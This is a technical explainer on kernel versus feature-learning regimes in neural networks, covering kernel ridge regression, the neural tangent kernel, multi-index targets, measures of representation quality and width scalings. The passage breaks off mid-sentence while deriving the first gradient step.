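# Feature learning versus kernel regimes: how a representation can become informative before predictions become accurate

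## Predictors, representations and how each is measured

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that an algorithm fits to examples so that it gives good answers on new inputs. Most predictors work in two stages. The first turns the input into a list of numbers, the representation, whose entries are the features. The second combines the features into an answer. In the kernel or lazy regime, training leaves the features essentially unchanged and fits only their weights. In the feature-learning or rich regime, training also changes the features to suit the task. Several theorems and experiments describe models whose representations already single out the relevant parts of the input while their predictions on new data are still poor.

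A fitted predictor can show which input coordinates matter before its predictions become accurate. In *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025) simulated inputs with d = 200 coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random. Every input had the label y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2·x3 plus a little noise, so the other 197 coordinates were irrelevant. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method whose features stay fixed, still had a large error on new inputs when the number of examples was of the order of d², or 40,000. To measure how strongly the prediction responds to each coordinate, they took the derivative of the fitted predictor with respect to that coordinate, squared it, and averaged over the training inputs. By this measure, x1, x2 and x3 stood out clearly from sample sizes of about d^0.6, or roughly 24 examples.

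The error is large because each of the four terms in the label has variance 1. A predictor that fits the three single-coordinate terms exactly but misses the product therefore still has an average squared error of 1, against a total variance of 4. The product is a third-degree term, and a fixed kernel of this kind needs on the order of d³ examples to fit it, which is eight million here. The single-coordinate terms are easier to fit, and they happen to involve every coordinate the label depends on. The figure of 24 examples deserves some caution because the plotted values are averages over five runs, and averaging makes the three coordinates stand out more than they would in a single run.

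### Two errors and two stages

Training error is the average squared difference between prediction and label on the examples used for fitting. Test error is the same average on new examples from the same source. When labels are noisy, test error cannot fall below the variance that remains in the label once the input is known (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023, *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*). Models with more parameters than examples can often reach zero training error, so a low training error is weak evidence of a low test error.

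Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, write the function to be learned in two stages, as f(x) = g(Φ(x)), where Φ is the feature map, and define feature learning as the estimation of Φ from data. They treat Φ separately because it may help to explain the predictor and because learning Φ first and g afterwards may be the better method. In a neural network, Φ usually stands for everything up to the last layer and g for the last layer, which is normally linear and is called the readout. This split is a convention, and researchers who study intermediate layers place it at the layer they are studying.

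Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use a basic model in which one matrix produces features and another reads them out, with a penalty on large weights only in the readout. They assume that the readout is always optimal for the current features, as it would be if it learned much faster than the features. Training then reduces to how the features change, which they can solve for exactly.

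### Kernels, ridge regression and the scale n = d^a

If the features are fixed, what remains is an old statistical problem. Ridge regression chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − θ·φ(xᵢ))² + λ‖θ‖²,

where φ(xᵢ) is the feature vector of example i and λ sets the penalty on large weights. With λ above zero the solution is unique even if there are more features than examples. The predictions depend on the features only through inner products K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). This function K is the kernel, a similarity score for pairs of inputs, and the fitted predictor is

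f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y.

Here k(x) lists the similarities between the new input and the n training inputs, the matrix K holds the similarities among the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and y lists the training labels. This method, kernel ridge regression (KRR), predicts with a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs. It needs only the similarities, not the features themselves, so there can be infinitely many features. The simulation above used the Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with the distance between two inputs. Very wide neural networks whose weights barely change during training behave much like KRR with a similarity function called the neural tangent kernel.

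The kernel (1 + x·x′)² is an example of a fixed representation. If each input has 200 coordinates, each equal to ±1, expanding the kernel gives a constant, the 200 single coordinates and the 19,900 products of two different coordinates. The single coordinates and the products all have the same strength. If the label is x1·x2, the representation already contains the right feature, but gives it no more strength than the other 19,899 products. Training on more data changes θ but not the features or their strengths.

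Theorists in this area measure the number of examples as a power of the input dimension, n = d^a. Misiakiewicz and Montanari treat kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), kernel ridge regression (KRR) fits the best polynomial approximation of degree ℓ and nothing beyond it. There are roughly d^ℓ/ℓ! separate terms of degree ℓ, so the number of examples needed to fit them is about the number of unknown coefficients. *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime* (2022) plots test error against log n / log d, which is the exponent a, and the curve has long flat stretches with sharp transitions between them. At d = 100, the exponents 1, 2 and 3 correspond to a hundred, ten thousand and a million examples. These results hold in the limit of large d, so the transitions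 will be blurred in an experiment with one or two hundred dimensions.

### Targets that depend on a few directions

Most of the theory concerns a particular kind of target, the multi-index model. The input has d coordinates, but the target depends on it only through r linear combinations of them, with r much smaller than d:

f(x) = h(Ux).

The r rows of U are perpendicular unit vectors, and the link function h can be nonlinear. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, use an example with d = 100 and r = 2. Take two perpendicular unit vectors u1 and u2, let z1 = u1·x and z2 = u2·x, and set

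y = z1·z2 + ½(z1² − 1)(z2² − 1) + noise.

Each input is a list of a hundred numbers, and the label depends on only two weighted sums of them, z1 and z2. Their weight vectors, u1 and u2, span a plane called the central subspace. When z1 and z2 are close to Gaussian, the label's second-degree and fourth-degree terms have equal variance, so each carries half of the signal. The second-degree term alone depends on both directions. In the experiments, the average outer product of a fitted kernel predictor's gradients revealed the plane at sample sizes where the test error was still large.

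*Estimating multi-index models with response-conditional least squares* (2020) defines the central subspace in general terms, using dimension-reduction subspaces. A subspace is a dimension-reduction subspace if, once the projection of x onto it is known, the rest of x does not help predict y. Many subspaces meet this condition, including the full d-dimensional space. The central subspace is their intersection, provided the intersection also meets the condition, which it does outside degenerate cases. The central mean subspace is defined similarly but concerns only the average of y for a given x, and the two coincide when the noise is independent of the input. Bruna and Hsu add the corresponding condition on the formula, which is that U must have the smallest r that works, because otherwise the model would not determine a particular subspace.

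The data can identify the plane spanned by z1 and z2, but not the two axes within it. If a = (z1 + z2)/√2 and b = (z1 − z2)/√2, then z1·z2 = (a² − b²)/2, which is the same function in rotated coordinates. A researcher who recovers a and b has therefore recovered everything the data can identify.

In principle, recovering the relevant subspace takes few examples. Bruna and Hsu estimate that around dr/ε² are needed for an error of ε, which grows only linearly with d, but the method that achieves this compares the likelihoods of an enormous set of candidate subspaces and requires too much computation to be practical. Whether faster estimators work depends on the shape of the link function. For Gaussian inputs, the simplest one averages yᵢxᵢ over the examples. In a single-index model (r = 1), this average points along the relevant direction unless the link function has an average slope of zero,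 as z² does, in which case it converges to zero. A second-order version averages yᵢ(xᵢxᵢᵀ − I) and works for z², but both estimators fail for z³ − 3z. On the two-direction example, the first estimator converges to zero while the second recovers the whole plane, so a failure to find structure may be due more to the estimator than to the data.

The target in the opening simulation is also a multi-index model, and the first three coordinate axes span its central subspace. The gradient of its linear part, x1 + x2 + x3, is the same vector, (1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0), at every input, so it spans only one of the three relevant directions. If the predictor had learned only the linear part, scoring coordinates one at a time would still pick out all three, but a method that looks for directions in general would find only one. Knowing which coordinates matter is a weaker requirement than knowing the central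 subspace, and it is enough here only because the relevant directions lie along the axes.

### What it means for a representation to be informative

It is tempting to describe a good representation as one that holds more information about the label. In the standard sense of information that is impossible. The mutual information of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, for an observer with unlimited computing power. It obeys the data-processing inequality: if a representation is computed from x alone, then

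I(Φ(x); y) ≤ I(x; y).

Training uses the labels of the training set, but those labels influence only the choice of Φ. Once Φ is fixed, Φ(x) cannot contain any information about the label of a fresh input x that was not already in x. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) points out the awkward consequence that, when measured by mutual information, no representation can score higher than the raw data it was built from.

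A simple example is y = x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The pair (x1, x2) determines the label, so it carries the full one bit of information about it. A linear readout of the pair has the form a·x1 + b·x2 + c. The label has mean zero and is uncorrelated with both x1 and x2, so the best linear readout has a = b = c = 0 and explains none of the variance (R² = 0). If the representation is instead the single feature x1·x2, it carries the same one bit, but a linear readout predicts the label perfectly.

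R² is the right score for "at chance" here because a linear classifier can get above-chance accuracy. With an offset, it can implement the rule "answer +1 only if both inputs are +1", which gets three of the four sign patterns right. Ordinary training would not find that rule, because the standard loss for linear classifiers is convex and has zero slope at zero weights. The fitted classifier therefore has zero weights and an accuracy of one half.

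If x1 and x2 are two coordinates among 200, there is an intermediate case between the raw inputs and the ideal feature.

| Representation | Shannon information about y | R² of the best linear readout | Noise-free examples that plain least squares needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 raw coordinates | 1 bit | 0 | no number suffices |
| all coordinates and all pairs | 1 bit | 1 | about 20,100 |
| x1·x2 alone | 1 bit | 1 | 2 |

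The last column comes from counting unknown weights, including the offset. It reflects how informative a representation is in the sense that matters most here, which is whether a simple readout can reach the answer from few examples. Whitney and colleagues measure this with ε sample complexity, the number of labelled examples needed to learn a readout whose expected loss is at most ε.

They also show that how good a representation looks depends on the readout and the amount of data. Suppose the label is the parity of some unknown subset of d bits, that is, whether the subset contains an odd number of ones. A representation that is a noisy copy of the label, wrong some fixed fraction of the time, gives decent accuracy at once but never improves. The raw bits are useless until there are about d examples, when Gaussian elimination can recover the subset and accuracy becomes nearly perfect, overtaking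 that of the noisy copy. The product x1·x2 is also a parity in ±1 notation, so a readout capable of such elimination could learn it from the raw inputs with a little over 200 clean examples, while a linear readout never will.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea as usable information, which depends on a fixed family V of allowed predictors. The V-information from x to y is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in V can reach without x, minus the lowest that any can reach with x. If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it equals R² times the variance of the label. For y = x1·x2, where the label's variance is 1, the V-information is therefore 0 from the raw pair and 1 from the product feature.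 In the paper's own example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with any label as the original message, but decrypting it makes the label far easier to predict.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) holds that nothing is violated, because a feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The second description seems better, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and V-information is a different quantity. The issue is still under discussion. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) lists the claim that deterministic processing cannot add information among three apparent paradoxes of information theory. In response, it proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data, excluding content that looks random to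 that observer.

V-information depends on the best predictor in V but not on how many examples it takes to find that predictor, so the second and third rows of the table get the same score despite a difference of about 20,000 examples. Sample size matters only when V-information is estimated from data, where the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove loosens as V grows richer. The number of examples needed is at least as relevant as the amount of usable information to the question of what a model gains before its test error falls.

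### Three yardsticks

When researchers know the true central subspace, as they do in simulations, they can measure directly how far an estimate is from it. They usually use the sine of the largest principal angle, which is the greatest distance from any unit vector in the estimated subspace to the true subspace. Zhu and colleagues (2026) define it as the largest singular value of ÛU⊥ᵀ, where the rows of Û span the estimate and the rows of U⊥ span everything perpendicular to the true subspace. A score of 0 means that the subspaces are identical. The measure is so strict that an estimate with u1 exactly right and u2 replaced by an irrelevant direction scores 1, the worst possible value. Two unrelated planes in 100 dimensions also score very nearly 1.

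For a network trained on real data, there is usually no known subspace to compare with, so researchers commonly use a linear probe instead. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) train a linear classifier to predict the label from one layer's activations, without changing the model. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' validation error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 on raw pixels to 0.31 at the last block they measured, even though by the data-processing inequality no layer can hold more information than the one before it. On handwritten digits, the random features of an untrained network cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%, so a good probe score is evidence of what training added only to the extent that it beats the untrained network's score. Whether the model uses the information a probe can read is a separate,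 disputed question.

A probe also depends on the label varying along a consistent direction, as Yang and colleagues show with two binary attributes, shape and colour. Suppose a representation encodes shape along one direction, colour along a second and their product along a third. The product lets a linear probe read combinations of the x1·x2 type, but it can also make a shape probe transfer less well between colours, because it tilts the direction that separates squares from circles one way for red objects and the opposite way for blue ones. If the product is as strong as shape itself, the directions for red and blue objects are perpendicular, and a shape probe trained on red objects performs at chance on blue ones.

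Kernel alignment needs neither a known subspace nor a trained probe. It compares the similarities that a representation assigns to pairs of inputs with the similarities of their labels. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, define the label kernel as the product y·y′, centre both kernels by subtracting the mean feature vector, and compute the correlation

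ρ = average(K·K′) / √(average(K²) · average(K′²))

over pairs of inputs, where K and K′ are the centred kernels. The result lies between 0 and 1. An earlier definition skipped the centring, and the omission turns out to matter. In a toy problem with all the negative examples at one point and all the positive ones at another, the uncentred score is only 0.71 when the classes are balanced, although a single line separates them perfectly; the centred score is 1. Across five benchmark datasets, the correlation between centred alignment and the accuracy of a kernel was between 0.94 and 0.998. The uncentred version did nearly as well on most of them, but on one its correlation with accuracy was −0.45.

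When the target is y = x1·x2 and the input has 200 coordinates, the raw inputs have an alignment of 0 and the product feature has an alignment of 1. The kernel (1 + x·x′)² has an alignment of about 0.007, because the useful feature is only one of 20,100 features of equal strength. Alignment therefore reflects this dilution, while V-information does not. A fixed kernel's alignment stays constant during training, so if the alignment of a network's features rises, the features must have changed.

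## The kernel regime and the number of examples it needs

Training can adjust every layer of a neural network and still leave its features almost unchanged. The trained network then makes nearly the same predictions as kernel ridge regression (KRR), so results about fixed kernels, including those on how many examples are needed, also apply to the network.

### From a network to a kernel

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ, and θ₀ for its random starting parameters. If training moves the parameters only a little, a first-order expansion describes the trained network well:

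f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The right-hand side is a linear model with features φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀) and weights θ − θ₀. The term f(x; θ₀) is an offset that training does not change. The model is linear in the parameters but usually not in x.

A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. In the kernel regime, its features are the derivatives of f with respect to the weights, computed at the random starting weights. The derivative with respect to the output weight aᵢ is σ(wᵢ·x), the activity of hidden unit i. The derivative with respect to entry j of wᵢ is aᵢxⱼσ′(wᵢ·x). With N hidden units and d inputs, this makes N + Nd features. The representation in the kernel regime is therefore larger than the hidden layer, because it also includes the Nd features that come from training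 the input weights.

The inner product of these features is the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

Two inputs are similar under this kernel if a parameter change that raises the output at one also tends to raise it at the other.

Now suppose that training reduces half the average squared error by very small gradient steps. Let rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the residual on example i. The parameters move at the rate −(1/n) Σ rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), and taking the inner product with ∇f(xⱼ) gives the resulting change in the prediction for example j:

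drⱼ/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ K(xⱼ, xᵢ) rᵢ.

The parameters now appear only through K. If K stays constant, this is a linear differential equation, and the eigenvectors of the matrix K/n split it into independent pieces. A component c of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ follows

c(t) = c(0)·e^(−μt).

Each component shrinks at its own rate, and the rates depend on the training inputs and the starting network but not on the labels.

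The rates can differ a lot. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, computed the three largest eigenvalues for a batch of 512 handwritten digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to a nearly constant function, so training halves an error in the overall level of the output in about 15 units of time. Halving an error takes about 640 units along the second component and about 890 along the third. They then trained networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer on a target that differed from the starting network only along the second component. In the theory, the prediction moves to the target in a straight line, and the predictions of wider networks strayed less from that line.

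If training runs for long enough and K is invertible on the training inputs, the residuals vanish. The prediction at a new input is then k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, the KRR formula with the penalty taken to zero, plus a term left over from the network's random initial output. This term is zero at the training inputs but not elsewhere. Researchers often remove it by making the initial output zero, for example by giving every hidden unit a copy with the opposite output weight. Stopping early leaves the components with small eigenvalues mostly unfitted, which has much the same effect as a penalty.

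### Two routes into the regime

All of this assumes that K stays constant, which networks generally don't satisfy. One way to keep K constant is to make the network very wide. Jacot and colleagues draw every weight from a standard Gaussian and divide each layer's sums by the square root of the width of the layer below. They prove that as the hidden layers widen, the NTK at the start of training converges to a kernel that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, not on the random draw. In the same limit, the kernel stays constant throughout training.

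A rough estimate for one hidden layer of m units shows why training can change the output while barely changing the kernel. Each unit's contribution to the output carries a factor 1/√m. If every unit's weights move by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, each unit changes the output by about 1/m, and together the m units change it by an amount of order 1. The kernel is an average over the same units, none of which has moved by more than about 1/√m, so it barely changes. The early layers still contribute to the fit. Jacot and colleagues' formula for the limiting kernel has one term from training the last layer and another from training the layers below it. They also plotted the kernel of a four-layer network before and after 200 training steps. With 500 units per layer it grew noticeably, while with 10,000 it stayed almost fixed.

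The other route is to multiply the output by a large number. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that the regime comes from scale, and that it can arise in almost any model with adjustable parameters. They compare how much a gradient step reduces the loss with how much it changes the gradient features. For squared error, the features stay nearly fixed while the loss falls if

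κ = ‖h₀ − y‖ · ‖D²h₀‖ / ‖Dh₀‖²

is much smaller than 1, where h₀ is the initial output, Dh₀ its first derivative with respect to the parameters, and D²h₀ its second derivative. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so κ falls as 1/α, provided that the initial output stays bounded.

A one-parameter model shows exactly how the scale α limits the change in the tangent kernel. Let f(x) = α(w² − 1)x, start at w = 1, where the output is zero, and train on the target y = x. The fit is perfect when w² = 1 + 1/α. The tangent kernel is 4α²w²xx′, so it grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α during training. It doubles when α = 1 and grows by 1% when α = 100. In the general theorem, the parameters also move by an amount of order 1/α over a fixed training time, and the outputs of the real and linearized models differ by an amount of the same order.

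Width is a special case of this. For one hidden layer of m units whose summed output is multiplied by a factor s(m), Chizat and colleagues bound the typical κ by a quantity of order 1/√m + 1/(m·s(m)). With s = 1/√m, both terms vanish as m grows, and the network enters the kernel regime. With s = 1/m, the second term stays at 1, and an arbitrarily wide network can keep changing its features. So wide networks are kernel methods only under a particular scaling, although it is the usual one.

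Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, vary the size of the initial weights instead, in a model simple enough to solve. The prediction is Σ βᵢxᵢ with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and every u and v starts at α. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, many choices of β fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent ends at the one that minimises

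α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

q behaves like z²/4 near zero and like |z|·log|z| far from zero. A large α therefore gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares, as a kernel method would, while a small α gives the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The small-α solution tends to have few nonzero coefficients, and no kernel norm reproduces it. If only r of the d true coefficients are nonzero, the large-α solution needs on the order of d examples and the small-α solution on the order of r log d. With d = 10,000 and r = 5, r log d is about 46.

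The kernel solution also depends on the relative sizes of the initial weights. If one coordinate starts with weights ten times as large as another's, a coefficient of the same size incurs a hundredth of the penalty on the coordinate with larger weights. In the small-α limit, these relative sizes have no effect.

Making the weights of a narrow network huge is an unnatural way to reach the kernel regime, because the activity of its internal units becomes very large. Woodworth and colleagues show how increasing the width avoids this. In a model that multiplies two matrices with inner dimension k, the regime depends on σ√k, where σ is the size of the initial prediction. If σ√k grows without limit, the model enters the kernel regime even if σ shrinks to zero. They prove this for a restricted class of measurements, and their experiments on filling in missing matrix entries showed the same behavior.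 In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard initializations fell right at the edge of the kernel regime, so we can't assume that an ordinary network is in it.

### What stays fixed and what the labels can change

In the kernel regime the features, the kernel and the learning rates of the components are all settled before training uses a single label. What remains to be learned is a set of n numbers. By a result called the representer theorem, any method that minimises a loss on the training examples plus a penalty on the kernel norm gives a predictor of the form

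f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ).

The labels affect only the weights aᵢ. In KRR these are a = (K + λI)⁻¹y, which is linear in y.

Suppose the target is the sum of an easy part and a hard part, such as x1 + x2 + x3 and x1·x2·x3. Because the kernel predictor is linear in the training labels, the predictor fitted to the sum is, for given training inputs, the sum of the predictors fitted to each part separately. Learning the easy part therefore doesn't help the method learn the hard part, even though both depend on the same coordinates.

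Small eigenvalues can also prevent a kernel-regime network from fitting its training data in a reasonable time. Chizat and colleagues trained a widened VGG-11, a standard image classifier, with its output multiplied by ten million. It reached 61.0% accuracy on its training images, compared with 99.9% under ordinary training. They attribute the low training accuracy of such networks to a badly conditioned linearized model, one whose eigenvalues range so widely that training hardly changes some components. Poor results from a linearized network therefore partly reflect optimization problems and do not by themselves measure how many examples its kernel needs.

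### Counting coefficients

The theory of how many examples a kernel needs is about the final KRR solution, not the optimization that leads to it. Suppose the inputs are isotropic, meaning equally variable in every direction, and the kernel depends only on the inner product, K(x, x′) = h(x·x′/d). Then the earlier degree rule applies, and n = d^(p+δ) examples, with p a whole number and 0 < δ < 1, recover only the part of the target of degree at most p. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) extended it to a wider class of problems, including inputs that are vectors of ±1 entries, in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*.

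The reason lies in the kernel's eigenvalues. A kernel of this form cannot distinguish between polynomials of the same degree that differ only by a rotation, so it gives every component of degree k the same eigenvalue, which is about h⁽ᵏ⁾(0)/dᵏ, where h⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative of h. Mei and colleagues note that, for large n, KRR multiplies the true coefficient of a component with eigenvalue μ by roughly

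μ / (μ + λ/n).

KRR recovers a component if nμ is much larger than the penalty and shrinks it to almost nothing if nμ is much smaller. Since μ is of order 1/dᵏ for a component of degree k, the threshold is about dᵏ examples.

Setting λ to zero does not avoid this. The high-degree part of the kernel gives each training input a similarity to itself and almost none to any other input, so it adds a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, as a positive λ would. This built-in penalty also explains why KRR can fit noisy training labels almost perfectly and still have the lowest test error that any kernel of this kind allows.

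The table shows this for d = 100 and inputs whose coordinates are ±1. Each squared coordinate equals 1, so the only terms of degree k are products of k different coordinates. The last column uses a total penalty of 1 and the kernel exp(x·x′/d), for which every h⁽ᵏ⁾(0) equals 1.

| Degree k | Number of products | dᵏ | Share of each coefficient recovered from 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 99.9% |
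| 2 | 4,950 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 3 | 161,700 | 1,000,000 | 9% |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 100,000,000 | 0.1% |

The second column counts the unknown coefficients, and 100,000 examples are too few to estimate 161,700 of them. These counts are smaller than dᵏ by a factor of about k!, which doesn't affect the theory because it concerns only the exponent. On a sphere the counts are slightly larger (5,049 for degree 2). The last column also shows that the change is gradual at d = 100. Although n = d^2.5 is halfway between two thresholds, KRR still misses 9% of each second-degree coefficient and recovers 9% of each third-degree one.

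The earlier two-direction target has half its signal in degree 2 and half in degree 4. At d = 100, the rule implies that the test error stays near half the signal variance from somewhat above ten thousand examples to somewhat below a hundred million. In this range, the gradients that Zhu and colleagues studied can already reveal the relevant plane.

Ghorbani and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that holds for any choice of the weights aᵢ, even one made with knowledge of the target, so a cleverer choice would not do better than KRR. A predictor of the form Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) is a combination of n functions, one for each training input. If n is far below the number of independent polynomials of degree p + 1, these functions leave nearly all of the space of those polynomials uncovered, and a target in that space chosen independently of the training inputs lies almost entirely in the uncovered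 part. More careful regularization, a different loss function or noise-free labels would therefore not help. The bound also applies to each target individually, while classical results usually concern the worst case over a large class of functions.

Depth does not help either, at least in fully connected networks. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians, the NTK depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, however many layers the network has. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example x1³ − 3x1 on a sphere. This function depends on only one coordinate, but it is purely third-degree, so no fully connected network in the kernel regime can beat a constant prediction until n is close to d³, which is a million examples at d = 100. The argument does not cover convolutional networks, whose kernels depend on how the pixels are arranged, or networks that change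 their features, which can learn some targets of this kind from far fewer examples.

Networks of finite width have a second limit. Mei and colleagues show that when the hidden weights stay at their random values and training fits only the N output weights, the smaller of n and N determines which degrees the model can fit. At d = 100, a network with a thousand such hidden units can fit little beyond a linear function, even with unlimited data. Ghorbani and colleagues saw this in a simulation where the random-feature model did no better than a constant prediction. The target was quadratic, the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half.

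### When the inputs are not isotropic

Real data don't look like a uniform sphere, and a kernel can do better on them than the rule suggests. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) reports that on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, KRR was about as accurate as a two-layer network and clearly more accurate than a linear fit. Fashion-MNIST has 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images. That is far fewer than 784², or about 615,000, so the rule suggests that a kernel should do little better than a linear fit.

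Their explanation is that the variation in images is concentrated in a few directions, mainly smooth, large-scale patterns, and that the label depends mostly on the same directions. They model this with a signal subspace of dimension d₀. The inputs have variance r² in each direction inside the subspace and variance 1 in each direction outside it, and the target depends only on the part inside. The degree rule then holds with d replaced by an effective dimension,

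d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

The eigenvalues explain this formula too. Raising the variance of a direction by a factor r² makes it count r² times as much in the inner product x·x′. Its first-degree eigenvalue therefore rises from about 1/d to about r²/d, and d/r² examples are enough to fit it. The number of examples needed stops falling at d₀, because the problem would still have d₀ dimensions even if the subspace were known and all other directions were discarded.

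Their simulations used d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. The formula gives the following orders of magnitude for three of the variances they tried.

| Variance r² in the signal directions | Effective dimension | Examples for degree 2 | Examples for degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 1,000,000 | about 10¹² |
| 8 | 128 | about 16,000 | about 270 million |
| 64 | 16 | about 256 | about 66,000 |

In the last row, the 16 signal directions together hold about half of the total variance, which is enough for the kernel to do as well as it would if the subspace were known in advance. When Ghorbani and colleagues plotted the test error of KRR against log n / log d_eff, the curves for different variances nearly coincided, as the theory predicts. The error of ordinary networks also rose as the signal variance fell, though more slowly, which Ghorbani and colleagues do not explain.

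They also tested the explanation on images by damaging them in two ways. First, they added noise to the fine detail of Fashion-MNIST images, in both the training and test sets, which spread the variance over more directions. The kernel methods lost accuracy quickly, and the network lost much less. Second, they kept the fine detail and replaced the large-scale patterns with random noise of the same mean and covariance. The images still varied mostly along the same few directions, but those directions no longer carried information about the label. Kernels again lost accuracy faster than networks, both on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The CIFAR-10 experiment compared a convolutional network with its own tangent kernel.

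The second experiment is more informative because it separates two properties that usually go together in images. The kernels' performance dropped, which suggests that low-dimensional inputs are not enough on their own and that a kernel does well when the directions with the most variance also matter for the label. Ghorbani and colleagues call their model highly stylized, since the low-dimensional structure of real images is probably not a flat subspace, and the experiments support the general pattern more than the exact formula. But the choice of d can change the predicted number of examples by many orders of magnitude, so a count based on the number of pixels is a poor guide to how a kernel will do on real images.

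## The feature-learning regime: strength and quality of learned features

As a network gets wider, the amount its features change during training shrinks towards zero in the kernel regime but stays the same in the feature-learning regime. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) defines the regimes by this difference and shows that the regime of a very wide network depends on how its initial weights and learning rates scale with width.

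### Scaling a network so that its features move

A network with one hidden layer of N units has output f(x) = Σ vᵢσ(wᵢ·x). A gradient step changes wᵢ in proportion to the output weight vᵢ, because a unit with a small output weight has little effect on the error. Under the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used, the output weights are about 1/√N and the learning rate does not depend on N. A step then changes each unit's activity by about 1/√N, or 0.01 when N = 10,000. The mean-field scaling reduces the output weights to about 1/N and multiplies the learning rate by N, so each unit's activity changes by about N × 1/N = 1. The output changes by an amount of order 1 under both scalings.

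The mean-field scaling applies only to networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, Yang and Hu propose the maximal-update scaling. The table compares it with the standard scaling, which is the default in PyTorch. Its entries omit constants that do not depend on the width.

| Layer | Initial weights, standard | Learning rate, standard | Initial weights, maximal-update | Learning rate, maximal-update |
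|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/N | 1 | N |
| Middle | 1/√N | 1/N | 1/√N | 1 |
| Last | 1/√N | 1/N | 1/N | 1/N |

The standard scaling uses one learning rate for all layers, and the last layer limits how large that rate can be. A step changes each of the N last-layer weights by about the learning rate, and these changes add up in the output, so a rate much above 1/N makes the output diverge as the network widens. The activities in a middle layer change by roughly the learning rate times the output weight times the number of inputs to each unit. Under the standard scaling this is 1/N × 1/√N × N = 1/√N, which puts the network in the kernel regime. Under the maximal-update scaling it is 1 × 1/N × N = 1. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that this scaling is maximal because a larger multiplier on any layer would make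 the activities, or their changes, grow without limit as the network widens.

Yang and Hu consider a family of scalings that includes all of these, in which the features move by about N^(−r). They prove that if training is stable and changes the output at all, a wide network learns features when r = 0 and behaves like a kernel method when r > 0. The theorem assumes particular smooth activation functions and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width. It also applies only in the limit of infinite width, so a finite network with the standard scaling can still learn features at practical widths.

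Yang and Hu also prove that when the features change, the similarities between inputs change too. Training therefore does more than rotate the features, which would leave every linear readout exactly as good as before. In the kernel limit the similarities stay fixed, so a new readout trained on pretrained features does no better than one trained on random features. Yang and Hu saw this with word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. In the kernel limit, the embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random, while in the feature-learning networks cities separated more clearly from states as the width grew.

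At a fixed width, changing the output scale α described earlier can move a network gradually between the regimes. Dividing the output by γ is the same as setting α = 1/γ, so a small γ makes training lazier. Setting γ = √N turns the scaling of Jacot and colleagues into the mean-field scaling.

### What one gradient step adds to the weights

Changes to the features help only if they are in a useful direction. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) worked out the direction of the first gradient step. Their network computes (1/√N) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where the aᵢ are random numbers of size about 1/√N that stay fixed. The number of examples n, the input dimension d and the width N all grow in proportion.

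The output is close to zero at the start, so the error on each example is nearly the label itself. If μ is the average slope of σ, a step with learning rate η changes the weights of unit i by approximately

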